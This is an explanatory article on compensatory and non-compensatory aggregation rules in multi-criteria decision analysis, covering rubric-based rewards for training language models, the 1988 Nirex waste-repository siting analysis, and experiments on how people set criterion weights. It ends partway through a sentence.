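# Compensatory and non-compensatory aggregation: from multi-criteria decision analysis to rubric rewards for AI

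## What it means for one criterion to make up for another

Multi-criteria decision analysis is the branch of operations research that deals with choices among options judged on several criteria. The options might be sites for a power station, bids for a public contract, or candidates for a job. Usually no option is best on every criterion, so someone has to combine the separate judgments into an overall one. The rule for combining them determines how far a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. A compensatory rule allows a large enough gain on other criteria to make up for any loss, while under a non-compensatory rule some losses are decisive however well the option does otherwise.

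Operations researchers and psychologists have worked on such rules since the 1950s. In the 2020s the same problem came up in training large language models. Developers check a model's answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, combine the results into one number, and train the model to raise that number. A rubric may have one item about a patient's safety and a dozen about tone and completeness. The rule for combining them determines whether doing well on the other items can make up for failing the safety item.

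### Scores, weights and dominance

The options being compared are called alternatives. *Decision-aid*, by Roy and Bouyssou, defines a criterion as a function that gives each alternative a number according to its desirability from one point of view, such as damage to the environment. That number is the alternative's score, and a higher score is always better here. Alternative *a* dominates alternative *b* when *a* is at least as good as *b* on every criterion. In that case *a* is at least as good overall, whatever anyone's values are, and no further rule is needed.

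The difficulty begins when the criteria conflict. Roy and Bouyssou give a small example with two alternatives and five criteria:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Criterion 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 30 | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| b | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

Three criteria favour a and two favour b, so a wins a simple count. If we add up the scores instead, b wins by 280 to 270. Someone else might refuse to call a as good as b, however many criteria favour a, because a trails by 70 points on the first criterion. The results differ because each person applies a different aggregation rule, which is a way of turning scores on separate criteria into an overall score, ranking or choice.

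The most familiar rule is the weighted sum:

V(a) = w₁g₁(a) + w₂g₂(a) + … + wₙgₙ(a)

Here gᵢ(a) is the score of a on criterion i, and wᵢ is a positive weight. The ratio of two weights gives the trade-off rate between their criteria. If w₁ is twice w₂, a gain of two points on criterion 2 cancels a loss of one point on criterion 1. This rate is the same everywhere on the scale. It also depends on the units of the scores, so a weight should reflect the value of the criterion's swing, the move from its worst to its best level among the alternatives. A common refinement applies a nonlinear function to each score before adding them. The trade-off rate between two criteria can then vary with the levels of those two, but not with the levels of any others.

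Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski (2007), in *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria*, object that people who use a weighted sum accept constant trade-off rates without having decided to. They consider this harmless for some pairs of criteria, such as operating cost and investment cost, because the price of bank credit supplies a rate for converting one into the other. They see no rational basis for any fixed rate between money and human lives. A rescue service with a limited budget arguably puts some price on a life, whether or not it names one. Wierzbicki and colleagues accept that a budget can be a constraint and that people judge trade-offs in particular situations, but they deny that such a local judgment yields a weight valid over the whole range of values.

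They also repeat a puzzle that the Finnish decision theorist Pekka Korhonen used to present at conferences. A buyer rates three products from 0 to 10 on quality and on cheapness. The first gets 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4.5 and 4.5. Many people would take the third, but no weighted sum ranks it first. With weights w and 1 − w, the first two products score 10w and 10(1 − w), so at least one of them scores 5 or more, while the third always scores 4.5. Wierzbicki and colleagues report a similar effect in Poland, where a law on public tenders required institutions to publish their criteria and weights in advance. Organisers found that they had to take either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one. Some narrowed the field with side constraints, and others added vague criteria such as "degree of satisfaction", which made the tenders less transparent.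 Wierzbicki and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened.

The other families of rules depart from the weighted sum in different places.

- Outranking methods compare alternatives in pairs and accept that one is at least as good as another if enough criteria support this and no single shortfall is large enough to veto it.
- A conjunctive rule accepts an alternative only if it reaches a minimum on every listed criterion.
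- A lexicographic rule decides by the most important criterion alone and turns to the next only to break a tie.
- A geometric mean multiplies scores instead of adding them, so that compensation is possible but grows more expensive as the weak score approaches zero; it would put Korhonen's balanced product first, because the other two each contain a zero.

Several of these rules use weights, but the weights don't all mean the same thing. In the outranking method ELECTRE I, a criterion's weight works like a number of votes, and Roy and Bouyssou warn against reading it as a trade-off rate. They conclude that the "importance" of a criterion has no definite meaning until one specifies which rule will use it. Saying that safety is twice as important as clarity therefore doesn't establish how much clarity would make up for a failure of safety.

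### Two meanings of "non-compensatory"

Writers on the subject use "non-compensatory" for two properties, and a rule can have either without the other.

The formal meaning comes from Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*. Take two alternatives x and y. Write P(x, y) for the set of criteria on which x is better, and P(y, x) for the set on which y is better. Preferences are non-compensatory in Fishburn's sense if these two sets settle every comparison:

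if P(x, y) = P(z, w) and P(y, x) = P(w, z), then x is preferred to y exactly when z is preferred to w.

The size of x's advantage on any criterion does not matter. If b's score on criterion 1 in the table above falls from 80 to 60, criteria 3, 4 and 5 still favour a, and criteria 1 and 2 still favour b, so a simple count gives the same result as before. But b's sum falls from 280 to 260, so a now wins with 270. The preference based on sums changes even though the same criteria favour each option, so adding these scores is compensatory in Fishburn's sense, while counting the criteria is not. *Notes on strict concordance relations* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2004) explains that rules of the counting kind distinguish only positive, neutral and negative differences on each criterion. A weighted majority vote among criteria belongs to the same class.

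In everyday use, by contrast, people call a rule non-compensatory when no collection of minor criteria can overturn a major one. Roy and Słowiński (2013), in *Questions guiding the choice of a multicriteria decision aiding method*, give a test that comes close to this meaning. Suppose two alternatives, a and b, are equal on every criterion except one, on which b is significantly worse. If improving b on other criteria can bring it level with a, the method allows compensation. By this test, additive methods allow it freely. A lexicographic method allows it only for criteria below the top one, and ELECTRE-type outranking methods allow it only under very restrictive conditions. Decision rules of the form "if the score on this criterion is at least so much, and on that one at least so much, then accept" do not allow it at all.

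Fishburn's definition rules out any effect from the size of a difference on a criterion, but he was aware that it still allows compensation in the everyday sense. He notes that criterion 1 may outweigh criterion 2 and criterion 3 separately, while criteria 2 and 3 together outweigh criterion 1.

Conversely, some rules that seem non-compensatory don't meet Fishburn's definition. One example is a conjunctive rule, such as an examination that students pass only by passing every subject. If one student passes everything and another fails only mathematics, the first gets the diploma and the second does not. If both had also failed history, neither would get the diploma, and the rule would treat them alike. The two students differ only in mathematics in both cases, so Fishburn's definition requires the same outcome in both. *An introduction to Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement with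 application to Noncompensatory Preferences* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) therefore lists conjunctive rules, and rules that judge an alternative by its worst score, as "intuitively" non-compensatory preferences that its framework, like Fishburn's, leaves out.

Two claims about compensation look contradictory but are compatible, because they concern different meanings of the term. Fishburn thought non-compensatory preferences "probably much less common than compensatory ones", but he was guessing how often people ignore the size of differences altogether. Roy and Słowiński asked whether a series of good results could make up for a very bad one. They went through twelve decision problems, most of them real cases that one of them had studied, and found this conceivable in three: the siting of a nuclear power plant, the engineering design of a chemical reactor, and one half of a plan for rural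 water supply. In the rest, they write, the decision maker would be reluctant to accept it. Their tally is weak evidence of how common such reluctance is, since they do not present the twelve cases as representative and both men have developed methods that limit compensation. It does show that experienced analysts meet decision makers who reject a trade-off that a weighted sum would make automatically.

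### A rubric about a feverish baby

An invented example illustrates both meanings. A parent tells an AI model that a young baby has a fever. Two competing answers from the model are judged on five pass/fail items.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent plainly to have the baby seen urgently | 4 | pass | fail |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | pass | pass |
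| Lists what to note down for the doctor | 2 | fail | pass |
| Uses plain words throughout | 2 | fail | pass |
| Acknowledges the parent's worry | 2 | fail | pass |
| Share of the 12 points | | 6/12 = 0.50 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

Answer A is curt, but it refers the family to a doctor. Answer B is kind, clear and thorough, but it omits the referral. B has a higher weighted sum than A, even though the referral has twice the weight of any other item.

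Other rules give other results on the same ten verdicts. A lexicographic rule that ranks the referral first selects A on that item alone. A cut-off on the referral eliminates B, which leaves A. Multiplying the five verdicts for each answer, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, gives both answers zero because each fails at least one item. With pass/fail items, an answer needs a pass on every item to get a nonzero product, so multiplication loses the partial compensation that a geometric mean allows between graded scores.

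In Fishburn's sense, the weighted sum in this example is non-compensatory. On a pass/fail item, either one answer passes and the other fails, which gives the item's full weight to the answer that passes, or the two answers tie and the item doesn't affect the comparison. Here the referral item favours A, the last three items favour B, and both answers pass the temperature item. The comparison is therefore 4 against 6, as it would be for any other pair of answers that divided the items in the same way. In the everyday sense, however, the rule is compensatory, as Roy and Słowiński's test confirms. If A lost the referral but passed two more of the minor items, it would still score 6 points.

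Suppose the referral has weight w and the other four items keep a weight of 2. A then scores w + 2 and B scores 8, so A wins if w exceeds 6. With w = 7, however, an answer that offers only the referral scores 7 and still loses to B. To ensure that no combination of the other four items can offset a missing referral, w must exceed 8, their combined weight. The referral is then worth more than half of all the points in the rubric, and adding a sixth item raises the required weight further. Applying the same reasoning to each criterion in a list, in order of priority, produces weights with which a sum reproduces a lexicographic rule.

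It matters a good deal that the items have only two levels. Fishburn proved that if every criterion has at least three levels which the person ranks, and the preferences put all alternatives in one consistent order with ties allowed, then the only non-compensatory preferences left in his sense are lexicographic ones. The core of the argument fits in three lines. Suppose that criterion 1 outweighs criterion 2 and also outweighs criterion 3, each taken singly, and compare three alternatives:

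- x is good on criterion 1, fair on 2, fair on 3;
- y is fair on criterion 1, good on 2, fair on 3;
- z is poor on criterion 1, good on 2, good on 3.

When x is compared with y, criterion 1 favors x and criterion 2 favors y, and x wins because criterion 1 outweighs criterion 2. When y is compared with z, criterion 1 favors y and criterion 3 favors z, and y wins because criterion 1 outweighs criterion 3. A consistent order then requires x to beat z, although only criterion 1 favors x and criteria 2 and 3 both favor z. A criterion that outweighs each of two others separately must therefore outweigh them together. A similar construction rules out exact balance between two sets of criteria.

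The middle alternative needs a grade of "fair" on criterion 1, between "good" and "poor". Pass/fail items have no such grade, so the chain can't be built. A rubric like the one above can therefore rank all answers consistently, ignore the size of differences and still let three minor items outweigh the referral. If its author switched to grades from 1 to 5 and still added them up, the sum would also become compensatory in Fishburn's sense, unless the weights fell so steeply that it ranked answers lexicographically.

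Attempts to treat compensation as a matter of degree do not remove the problem. *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (multi-criteria decision making) proposed four variants of Fishburn's definition, apparently as a step toward a scale for ordering aggregation procedures, but a reviewer thought that goal was still far away. In their 2002 slides, Bouyssou and Pirlot suggested counting how many sizes of difference a person's preferences distinguish on any one criterion. A count of three marks a strictly non-compensatory relation. The count for the fever rubric is three whether the referral weighs 4 or 40, so the count does not reflect a difference that a parent would care about.

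### From verdicts to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe how a rubric enters this process. The model in training is the policy, a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A judge, typically a second language model, reads an answer y to a prompt x and gives a score s(cₖ, x, y) on each criterion cₖ of the rubric. An aggregation rule then reduces these scores to a single number, and the basic version that Shan and Shao give is a weighted sum:

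r(x, y) = w₁s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K s(c_K, x, y)

For pass/fail items, each s is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and dividing by the total weight gives the shares of points in the fever example. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model before this stage. Besides the weighted sum, Shan and Shao's overview includes methods that learn the aggregation and one that multiplies scores over the steps of a chain of reasoning.

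A doctor who read B's checklist would see which item had failed, but the training algorithm receives only the combined reward. A reward of 0.67 may stand for a missing referral or for two missing courtesies, and the update to the policy is the same either way. The aggregation therefore has to preserve any priority that the rubric's author wants to give the referral.

Many of these systems train with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Of the 19 methods in Shan and Shao's overview, eight use it and a ninth uses an extension. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the judge and the aggregation rule assign a reward to each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the standard version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with above-average rewards become more probable, and those with below-average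 rewards become less probable. Adding the same amount to every reward in the group therefore has no effect.

If the group consists of A and B, their average is 0.58. B lies above it and A below, so the update makes answers without a referral more likely. If the referral weighs 7 instead of 4, A has 9/15 = 0.60 and B has 8/15 = 0.53, so the update favors answers with a referral. If the weights stay as they were but the group includes a third answer that passes all five items, the average rises to 0.72. A and B then both fall below the average and become less likely, A more so than B. The damage that poor weights do therefore depends on what other answers the policy writes.

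An item that every answer in the group passes, or every answer fails, adds nothing to the differences between their scores, just as the temperature item dropped out of the comparison between A and B. If none of the sampled answers contains a referral, the rubric does not push the policy towards one, however much weight the item has. A strict rule such as the product can also leave the policy without guidance. It gives both A and B zero, so the rubric has no influence on an update from that pair, even though one of them refers the baby to a doctor.

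## Ranking sites for a radioactive waste store by weighted sum

In the late 1980s the company Nirex was looking for a place to bury radioactive waste in the UK. It had screened more than 500 sites and had twelve left, none of them best on every criterion, and it wanted a shorter list to investigate in detail. In the autumn of 1988 the Decision Analysis Unit of the London School of Economics helped Nirex rank the twelve with a weighted sum. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, describes the work as a case study. *Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Recommending Sites to be Investigated for Their Suitability*, by Phillips, who had run the meetings, later set out the scores and weights for a public inquiry. With its tables, anyone could redo the sums and work out how large a gain on one criterion made up for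 a loss on another.

Twelve specialists in costs, transport, geology, safety and planning met five times between September and November. They split one offshore site into a shallow and a deep version, which made thirteen alternatives. To find the criteria, Phillips asked them to play the parts of people with a stake in the choice, from the Treasury to local residents, and to write down what mattered. They arranged the results as a tree with four main branches and thirty criteria at the tips:

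- costs (four criteria), covering the construction and operation of the repository and of the transport to it;
- robustness (nine), meaning how likely a site was to perform as expected once investigators knew more about it;
- safety (eight), covering accidental deaths and radiation doses before and after the repository closed;
- environment (nine), including landscape, jobs, effects on nearby residents and whether the area already had a nuclear establishment.

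### Putting pounds and doses on one scale

A value function converts a measurement, such as a cost in pounds, into a number for how much that level is worth to the people deciding. The Nirex group used scales from 0 to 100. The capital cost of transport ranged from £60 million to £710 million, so the cheap end got 100, the expensive end got 0, and everything between lay on a straight line:

v(x) = 100 × (710 − x) / 650

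Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland, would have cost £185.9 million and scored 81, while Sellafield B, in Cumbria, would have cost £88.6 million and scored 96. Much of the waste came from Sellafield, so it would not have had to travel as far to Sellafield B.

A straight-line value function implies that saving a million pounds is worth the same at either end of the cost range, but people's preferences don't always fit that assumption. In *Evaluation and Decision Models*, Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues describe a student choosing a fast used car. Cutting the time over a kilometre from 29.6 to 29 seconds means little to him, because he thinks both are slow, but a similar cut from 29 to 28.3 matters a lot, so a curved value function is needed to represent his preferences.

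The Nirex group drew a curve to score sites on the yearly radiation dose that the most exposed person would receive after closure. The score fell to zero at 0.1 millisieverts and stayed there, so a site with twice that dose would have lost no further points. For criteria without a natural unit, such as landscape, the group judged the scores directly, giving the best site 100 and the worst 0. Phillips then tested the spacing of these scores by asking, for example, whether the gap between sites at 80 and 40 was really twice the gap between sites at 40 and 20.

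### Weighing the swings

A point on one of these scales may not be worth the same as a point on another, so the scores still can't be added. In swing weighting, people make the points comparable by judging how much the move from 0 to 100 on one criterion matters compared with the same move on another. Their answer depends on what they care about and how far the alternatives differ on each criterion. In the manual's practice example, a father buying a toaster cares most about even toasting, but every toaster on the shortlist toasts more evenly than average. The family therefore gives evenness half the weight of price.

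The group set the weights for costs in proportion to how much each cost varied. Capital costs varied by £650 million for transport and £1,650 million for the repository, which gave weights of 40 and 100. Operating costs varied by £1,650 million for transport and £3,300 million for the repository, which gave weights of 100 and 200. Most of the other criteria needed judgment, and Phillips checked those judgments for consistency. For example, if one criterion had a weight of 100 and another had 80, going from 0 to 80 on the first should be worth as much as going from 0 to 100 on the second. When the group disagreed, it changed the scores or the weights.

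The group had more trouble weighting the four main branches. Equal weights implied trade-offs between costs and deaths that it found unacceptable, so it settled on 100 for costs, 20 for robustness, 10 for safety and 10 for environment. Phillips insists that these weights meant the difference in costs between the sites mattered ten times as much as the difference in safety, not that money was ten times as important as safety. Earlier screening had already removed sites that looked unsafe. He traces the ratio to a value of £300,000 per life, twice what the National Radiological Protection Board then recommended.

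A swing weight applies to a particular range, so changing the range without changing the weight distorts the result. Bouyssou and colleagues show this with the student's cars. They divided each measurement by the highest in the set and applied fixed weights to fourteen cars, and a Nissan ranked just ahead of a Peugeot. When they reduced the set to four cars and repeated the division with the same weights, the Peugeot led. The Nirex group avoided this distortion by keeping its original ranges when it dropped sites.

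### How much one point buys

A criterion's final weight is its share of its branch multiplied by the branch's share of the whole. Repository operating cost had 200 of the 440 points under costs, and costs had 100 of the 140 points at the top level, so its final weight was 200/440 × 100/140, or 32.5 percent. A site's total is the sum of its thirty scores, each multiplied by its criterion's final weight.

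Sellafield B came first with 87, and Sites 6 and 7 followed with 85 each. The scores and weights that Phillips published explain the gap between Sellafield B and Site 6, which was about 1.6 points before rounding:

| Criterion | Final weight (%) | Sellafield B | Site 6 | Effect on Sellafield B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport operating cost | 16.23 | 78 | 58 | +3.2 |
| Nearness to a nuclear establishment | 1.30 | 100 | 0 | +1.3 |
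| Transport capital cost | 6.49 | 96 | 81 | +1.0 |
| Geological certainty | 3.27 | 34 | 76 | −1.4 |
| Dose to the most exposed person after closure | 3.18 | 60 | 99 | −1.2 |
| Effects on the local population | 2.60 | 25 | 65 | −1.0 |
| The other 24 criteria | | | | −0.3 |
| Total | | 87 | 85 | +1.6 |

One point on transport operating cost adds 0.162 to a site's total, and one point on the dose criterion adds 0.032, so a one-point gain on transport operating cost offsets a loss of about five points on dose. Sellafield B's 20-point advantage on transport operating cost represented a saving of £330 million over fifty years. That advantage alone would have offset a fall from 100 to 0 on the dose scale.

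The same arithmetic converts the model's scores into money, with one point of the total worth about £102 million. The scale for accidental deaths among the public ran from 0 to 45 and had a final weight of 0.14 percent, so the difference between its ends was worth about £14 million. That is roughly £315,000 per death avoided, which matches the group's £300,000 after allowing for rounding. If the four branches had carried equal weights, each death avoided would have been worth about £3 million, so the trade-offs called "seriously unacceptable" were ones that valued a life much more highly.

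A criterion with a small weight can also account for most of the gap between two sites. When a critic questioned the credit for being near an existing nuclear establishment, Phillips replied that its weight was only 1.3 percent and that it had almost no impact on the result. Without it, Sellafield B would still have been ahead of Site 6, but its lead would have fallen from 1.6 points to about 0.3.

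### Other weights, and a site that could not win

The group recalculated the totals with weights that stood for other points of view. These are the results for the nine sites in its final round, with the branch weights in the order costs, robustness, safety, environment:

| Site | Base case (100, 20, 10, 10) | Economic (200, 40, 0, 10) | Equal (100 each) | National environmental (0, 20, 20, 20) | Local (0, 10, 50, 50) |
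|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellafield B | 87 | 88 | 77 | 72 | 71 |
| Site 6 | 85 | 86 | 80 | 77 | 68 |
| Site 7 | 85 | 86 | 77 | 73 | 66 |
| Site 3 | 82 | 85 | 72 | 68 | 57 |
| Dounreay | 81 | 82 | 76 | 74 | 60 |
| Site 2 | 81 | 83 | 76 | 74 | 56 |
| Offshore West, shallow | 64 | 63 | 60 | 58 | 75 |
| Offshore West, deep | 55 | 50 | 64 | 68 | 83 |
| Offshore East | 16 | 15 | 29 | 36 | 58 |

For the local view, the group also changed 23 weights further down the tree. Sellafield B leads only in the two columns where costs carry most of the weight. Site 6 leads under equal weights and under the national environmental view, and the deep offshore site leads under the local view. The group then varied one weight at a time. Robustness had 14 percent of the total weight in the base case. Sellafield B stayed first until that share reached about 22 percent. Site 6 then took first place, and Site 3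 took it at 40 percent. Much the same sites stayed near the top when pessimistic estimates replaced the best guesses. These results were fairly reassuring for a shortlist, since a handful of sites kept doing well, but they gave little support for choosing any one of them as the winner.

Site 7 never comes first in the table, and there is a structural reason for this. When the group combined safety and environment into a single heading, "impacts", the three leading sites scored as follows:

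| Site | Costs | Robustness | Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellafield B | 92 | 75 | 71 |
| Site 7 | 89 | 82 | 69 |
| Site 6 | 87 | 88 | 71 |

Site 7 scores between the other two sites on costs and robustness, and neither of them dominates it. Yet it can't come first under any weighting of these three headings. A hypothetical mixture of two parts Sellafield B and three parts Site 6 would score 0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 87 = 89 on costs, 82.8 on robustness and 71 on impacts, so it equals Site 7 on costs and beats it on the other two. The mixture's weighted sum is 0.4 times Sellafield B's plus 0.6 times Site 6's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If costs take all the weight, Sellafield B wins with 92. With any other weights the mixture beats Site 7, so at least one of the two real sites does too.

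On a graph of costs against robustness, Site 7 lies below the straight line that joins its two rivals. A weighted sum can never rank such a point first, and the balanced product in Korhonen's puzzle lost for the same reason. The group lost little by passing over Site 7, because Site 6 was geologically similar and also fairly balanced. The result assumes that safety and environment count equally within impacts. If they have separate weights, Site 7 can rank above both of the others.

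An additive model can reward balance if it uses curved value functions to convert ratings into values before adding them. Suppose the buyer in Korhonen's puzzle feels that a rating of 4.5 out of 10 delivers 60 percent of the value on each criterion. The balanced product then totals 60 + 60 = 120, while each extreme product totals 100. The Nirex group used straight-line value functions almost everywhere, so its model could not reward balance in this way.

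### When adding is justified

Even with well-chosen value functions, addition represents someone's preferences only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. This means that if two alternatives have the same levels on any subset of the criteria, changing those levels in the same way for both doesn't change which alternative is preferred. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that with three or more relevant criteria, a complete and consistent ranking, and some technical conditions, this independence guarantees that there are value functions whose sum reproduces the ranking. Keeney and Raiffa made the condition central to applied decision analysis in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

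The condition concerns preferences, so correlation between criteria doesn't violate it. Cars with better interiors usually cost more, but most people want a good interior and a low price whatever the level of the other. Bouyssou and colleagues give the standard example of a violation, a diner who prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat.

A more awkward case arises when one criterion matters only if a repository also meets another. Suppose some repositories have leak sensors that serve only to direct repairs. The sensors are worthless if crews can't return to the vaults, but a weighted sum has to give them the same number of points whether or not crews can. A positive weight gives credit for useless sensors in a sealed repository, and the only way to avoid that is a weight of zero, which also gives no credit for useful sensors in a repository that crews can enter. Items in a rubric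 for an AI model's answer can depend on each other in the same way.

The Department for Communities and Local Government proposes asking whether people can score the options on one criterion without knowing how they score on the others. If they can't, the criteria depend on each other, but criteria that pass this test can still be unsuitable for a weighted sum. Suppose the criteria are the number of waste trains, the number of people living beside the line, and the cost. Fewer trains, fewer neighbours and a lower cost are each better whatever the other scores, so all three criteria pass. But the amount worth paying to cancel one train depends on how many people it passes. The trade-off between trains and money therefore changes with the number of neighbours, and no additive model can reproduce that, whatever curve it uses to convert each criterion into a value.

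The manual suggests merging criteria that interact. One of the Nirex criteria does this by multiplying trains by distance to give the kilometres they run through urban areas each year. Another remedy is to reject any alternative that falls below a minimum level, so that those remaining are all good enough for losses and gains to offset each other. Phillips relied on this argument, since the first screening had removed unacceptable sites. He skipped some checks of independence because he thought violations seldom mattered in practice and the aim was only a shortlist. He also believed that his way of eliciting weights would have exposed a serious violation. Skipping checks is reasonable when several sites go forward for further study, but it is riskier when only one does.

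### What happened at Sellafield

The group recommended investigating at least three sites. Each of its lists contained Sellafield B, either Site 6 or Site 7, and at least one of Dounreay and Site 2. In January 1989 the Secretary of State for the Environment announced only Sellafield B and Dounreay, and in the summer of 1990 Nirex dropped Dounreay. By 1994 Nirex wanted to build an underground laboratory at Sellafield to test the rock. Cumbria County Council refused permission and Nirex appealed. The public inquiry heard 73 witnesses over 66 days, according to The Independent. The Secretary of State, John Gummer, dismissed the appeal on 17 March 1997, according to *Initial Recommendations on the Long Term Management of Intermediate Level Radioactive Waste* (1998) by RWMAC, the government's advisory committee on radioactive waste.

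The inspector did not object to the method, but the Department for Communities and Local Government reports that he thought safety deserved more weight and used the analysis to argue that Nirex should have examined Site 6. Haszeldine and Smythe, two geologists critical of Nirex, list its poor understanding of the proposed site's geology and groundwater among his reasons for rejecting the proposal. Nirex had spent about £400 million by then.

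The 1988 scores contained a hint of this trouble. Sellafield B got 34 for geological certainty, the lowest of the nine sites in the final round. The criterion had a weight of only 3.3 percent, so the low score put Sellafield B just 1.4 points behind Site 6 on that criterion, and cheap transport more than made up the difference. A minimum score of 50 would have eliminated Sellafield B and none of the other eight. Such a threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, though, and the analysts never recommended that Nirex commit to a single site.

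### The case for naming a price, and the case against

Defenders of compensation first argue that it makes decisions more consistent. Suppose an agency refuses to put a price on a life. It spends £5 million at one site to prevent one death, but turns down measures at another that would prevent deaths for £500,000 each. The same £5 million could have prevented ten deaths. The agency would have seen the mistake if it had set a price per death prevented and applied it at every site.

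They also argue that people who refuse to trade usually trade anyway. Anyone who picks the cheaper of two sites when the other is safer has accepted some price for the extra risk, even if they haven't worked it out. The same is true of an agency that sets a strict minimum for safety. Each time it raises the minimum it loses some cheaper sites, so where it stops reflects a judgment of how much more safety is worth. Wierzbicki and colleagues' objection to fixed rates between money and lives is weaker here, because the Nirex rate had to hold only over a scale of 0 to 45 deaths.

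Explicit numbers also make a decision easier for opponents to attack. In the United States, analysts ranked five possible sites for nuclear waste by a similar method, and the Department of Energy then chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth. The ranking made it obvious that the department had not chosen the top three. The Department for Communities and Local Government recounts that a congressional investigation and 46 lawsuits followed, and that the investigators supported the analysis but criticised the Department of Energy's decision process.

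Critics answer that the numbers are often too imprecise for the way people use them. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that analysts seldom vary all the uncertain inputs thoroughly enough, and that when they do, several alternatives are often practically tied. At Nirex, the lead of 1.6 points over Site 6 was worth about £160 million, or around 6 percent of the group's expected cost for Sellafield B. Bouyssou and colleagues see methods that account for imprecision from the start, such as outranking, as an alternative.

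A second objection is about who sets the trade-off rate. The savings from cheap transport go to whoever pays for the repository, while the radiation dose falls on people nearby, so the savings offset the dose only in the summed score. Andrew Stirling, who gave evidence for Greenpeace, argued that the weights should represent wider society. Phillips replied that society has many sets of weights and that the group had simulated several of them. But specialists' guesses about what residents want are a poor substitute for asking them, and Greenpeace objected that only specialists had taken part. The public also could not challenge the trade-offs while the choice was being made. Morris (2005) reported in *Revealed* that the list of twelve sites had stayed secret since the 1980s.

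Nirex staff later conceded part of this. In *Concepts That Could Aid a Site Selection Process*, Atherton, Hooper and Mathieson (2004) wrote that inadequate public involvement had contributed to the failure of British waste policy, and they discussed letting communities volunteer and giving them a veto. The UK government's 2008 white paper, *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely*, adopted an approach based on volunteering and partnership. If a community can withdraw, it can rule out a site however much that site would save on transport. A committee that the government set up in 2003 still used weighted criteria to compare ways of managing the waste, but only after consulting the public widely. *Nuclear risk management on stage*, by analysts who worked on the exercise, describes the committee's recommendations as remarkably well received.

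## Experiments on how people set weights

The Nirex group settled its weights over five meetings, with Phillips checking the group's answers against one another. Most people who set weights have no such help and rely on a general sense of each criterion's importance. Since the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts have run experiments to test whether weights set this way can serve as trade-off rates.

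### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose a tenant choosing between four flats cares only about the monthly rent and the journey to work, and would pay £10 more a month for a journey one minute shorter. She scores the flats on each criterion, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best.

| Flat | Rent | Journey | Rent score | Journey score | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £800 | 34 min | 100 | 40 | 70 |
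| B | £1,000 | 10 min | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| C | £900 | 50 min | 75 | 0 | 37.5 |
| D | £1,200 | 18 min | 0 | 80 | 40 |

The rents differ by up to £400 and the journeys by up to 40 minutes, which is also worth £400 at her rate. Each criterion therefore gets a weight of 0.5, and B comes first. Then the landlord withdraws D. The remaining rents run only from £800 to £1,000, and the tenant rescales the scores to match.

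| Flat | Rent score | Journey score | Total, weights still ½ and ½ | Total, weights ⅓ and ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 50 | 66.7 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 25 | 16.7 |

A point of rent score used to stand for £4 and now stands for £2, while a point of journey score still stands for £4. Rent should therefore weigh half as much as the journey. If the tenant leaves the weights equal, A now scores higher than B, although neither flat has changed and she would still pay £10 to shorten the journey by a minute. B regains first place only when the weight on the journey passes 0.625, three quarters of the way from 0.5 to the correct value of two thirds.

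Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, derive the general rule. If the range of a criterion with weight w changes by a factor T, measured in value, and all the weights add up to one, the new weight should be

w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

For the tenant, T is ½ and w is ½, so w′ is ⅓.

The question "how important is rent?" therefore has no definite answer until someone says which difference in rent is at stake.

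### Range insensitivity

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had 24 psychology students weight six criteria for apartments and six for sites of liquefied gas plants. The students used SMART, a procedure in which people give the least important criterion 10 points and judge the others as multiples of it. They were instructed to take the ranges into account and given an explanation, with an example, of what a weight meant. They then repeated both problems with a different range on one criterion. In the apartment problem, the number of break-ins a year ran from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other.

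Four students could not follow the instructions. The other twenty produced forty revised weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and five did not change. Only one of the forty was correct. However, the required changes were small, so random variation could have hidden a slight sensitivity to range.

To rule that out, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt gave 69 other students a much simpler problem. Three cars differed only in weight and in fuel economy, which ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon. The experimenter had already assigned importance weights of 0.667 to fuel economy and 0.333 to car weight. The students then had to imagine that every car's mileage had doubled, which should raise fuel economy's importance weight to 0.8. Of 34 students asked whether the importance weights should change, 24 said no and five gave the right figures. The other 35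 received a hint that a change was needed. Two thirds of their usable answers changed the weights in the wrong direction, though the researchers suspected that the hint's wording had confused these students.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires when an attribute's range changed. The bias was worse when people stated ratios of importance directly than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression. Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index that equals 0 when someone ignores the change in range and 1 when they fully correct for it. Participants in their study averaged 0.34, according to Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

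Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking. Monat gives the index for each:

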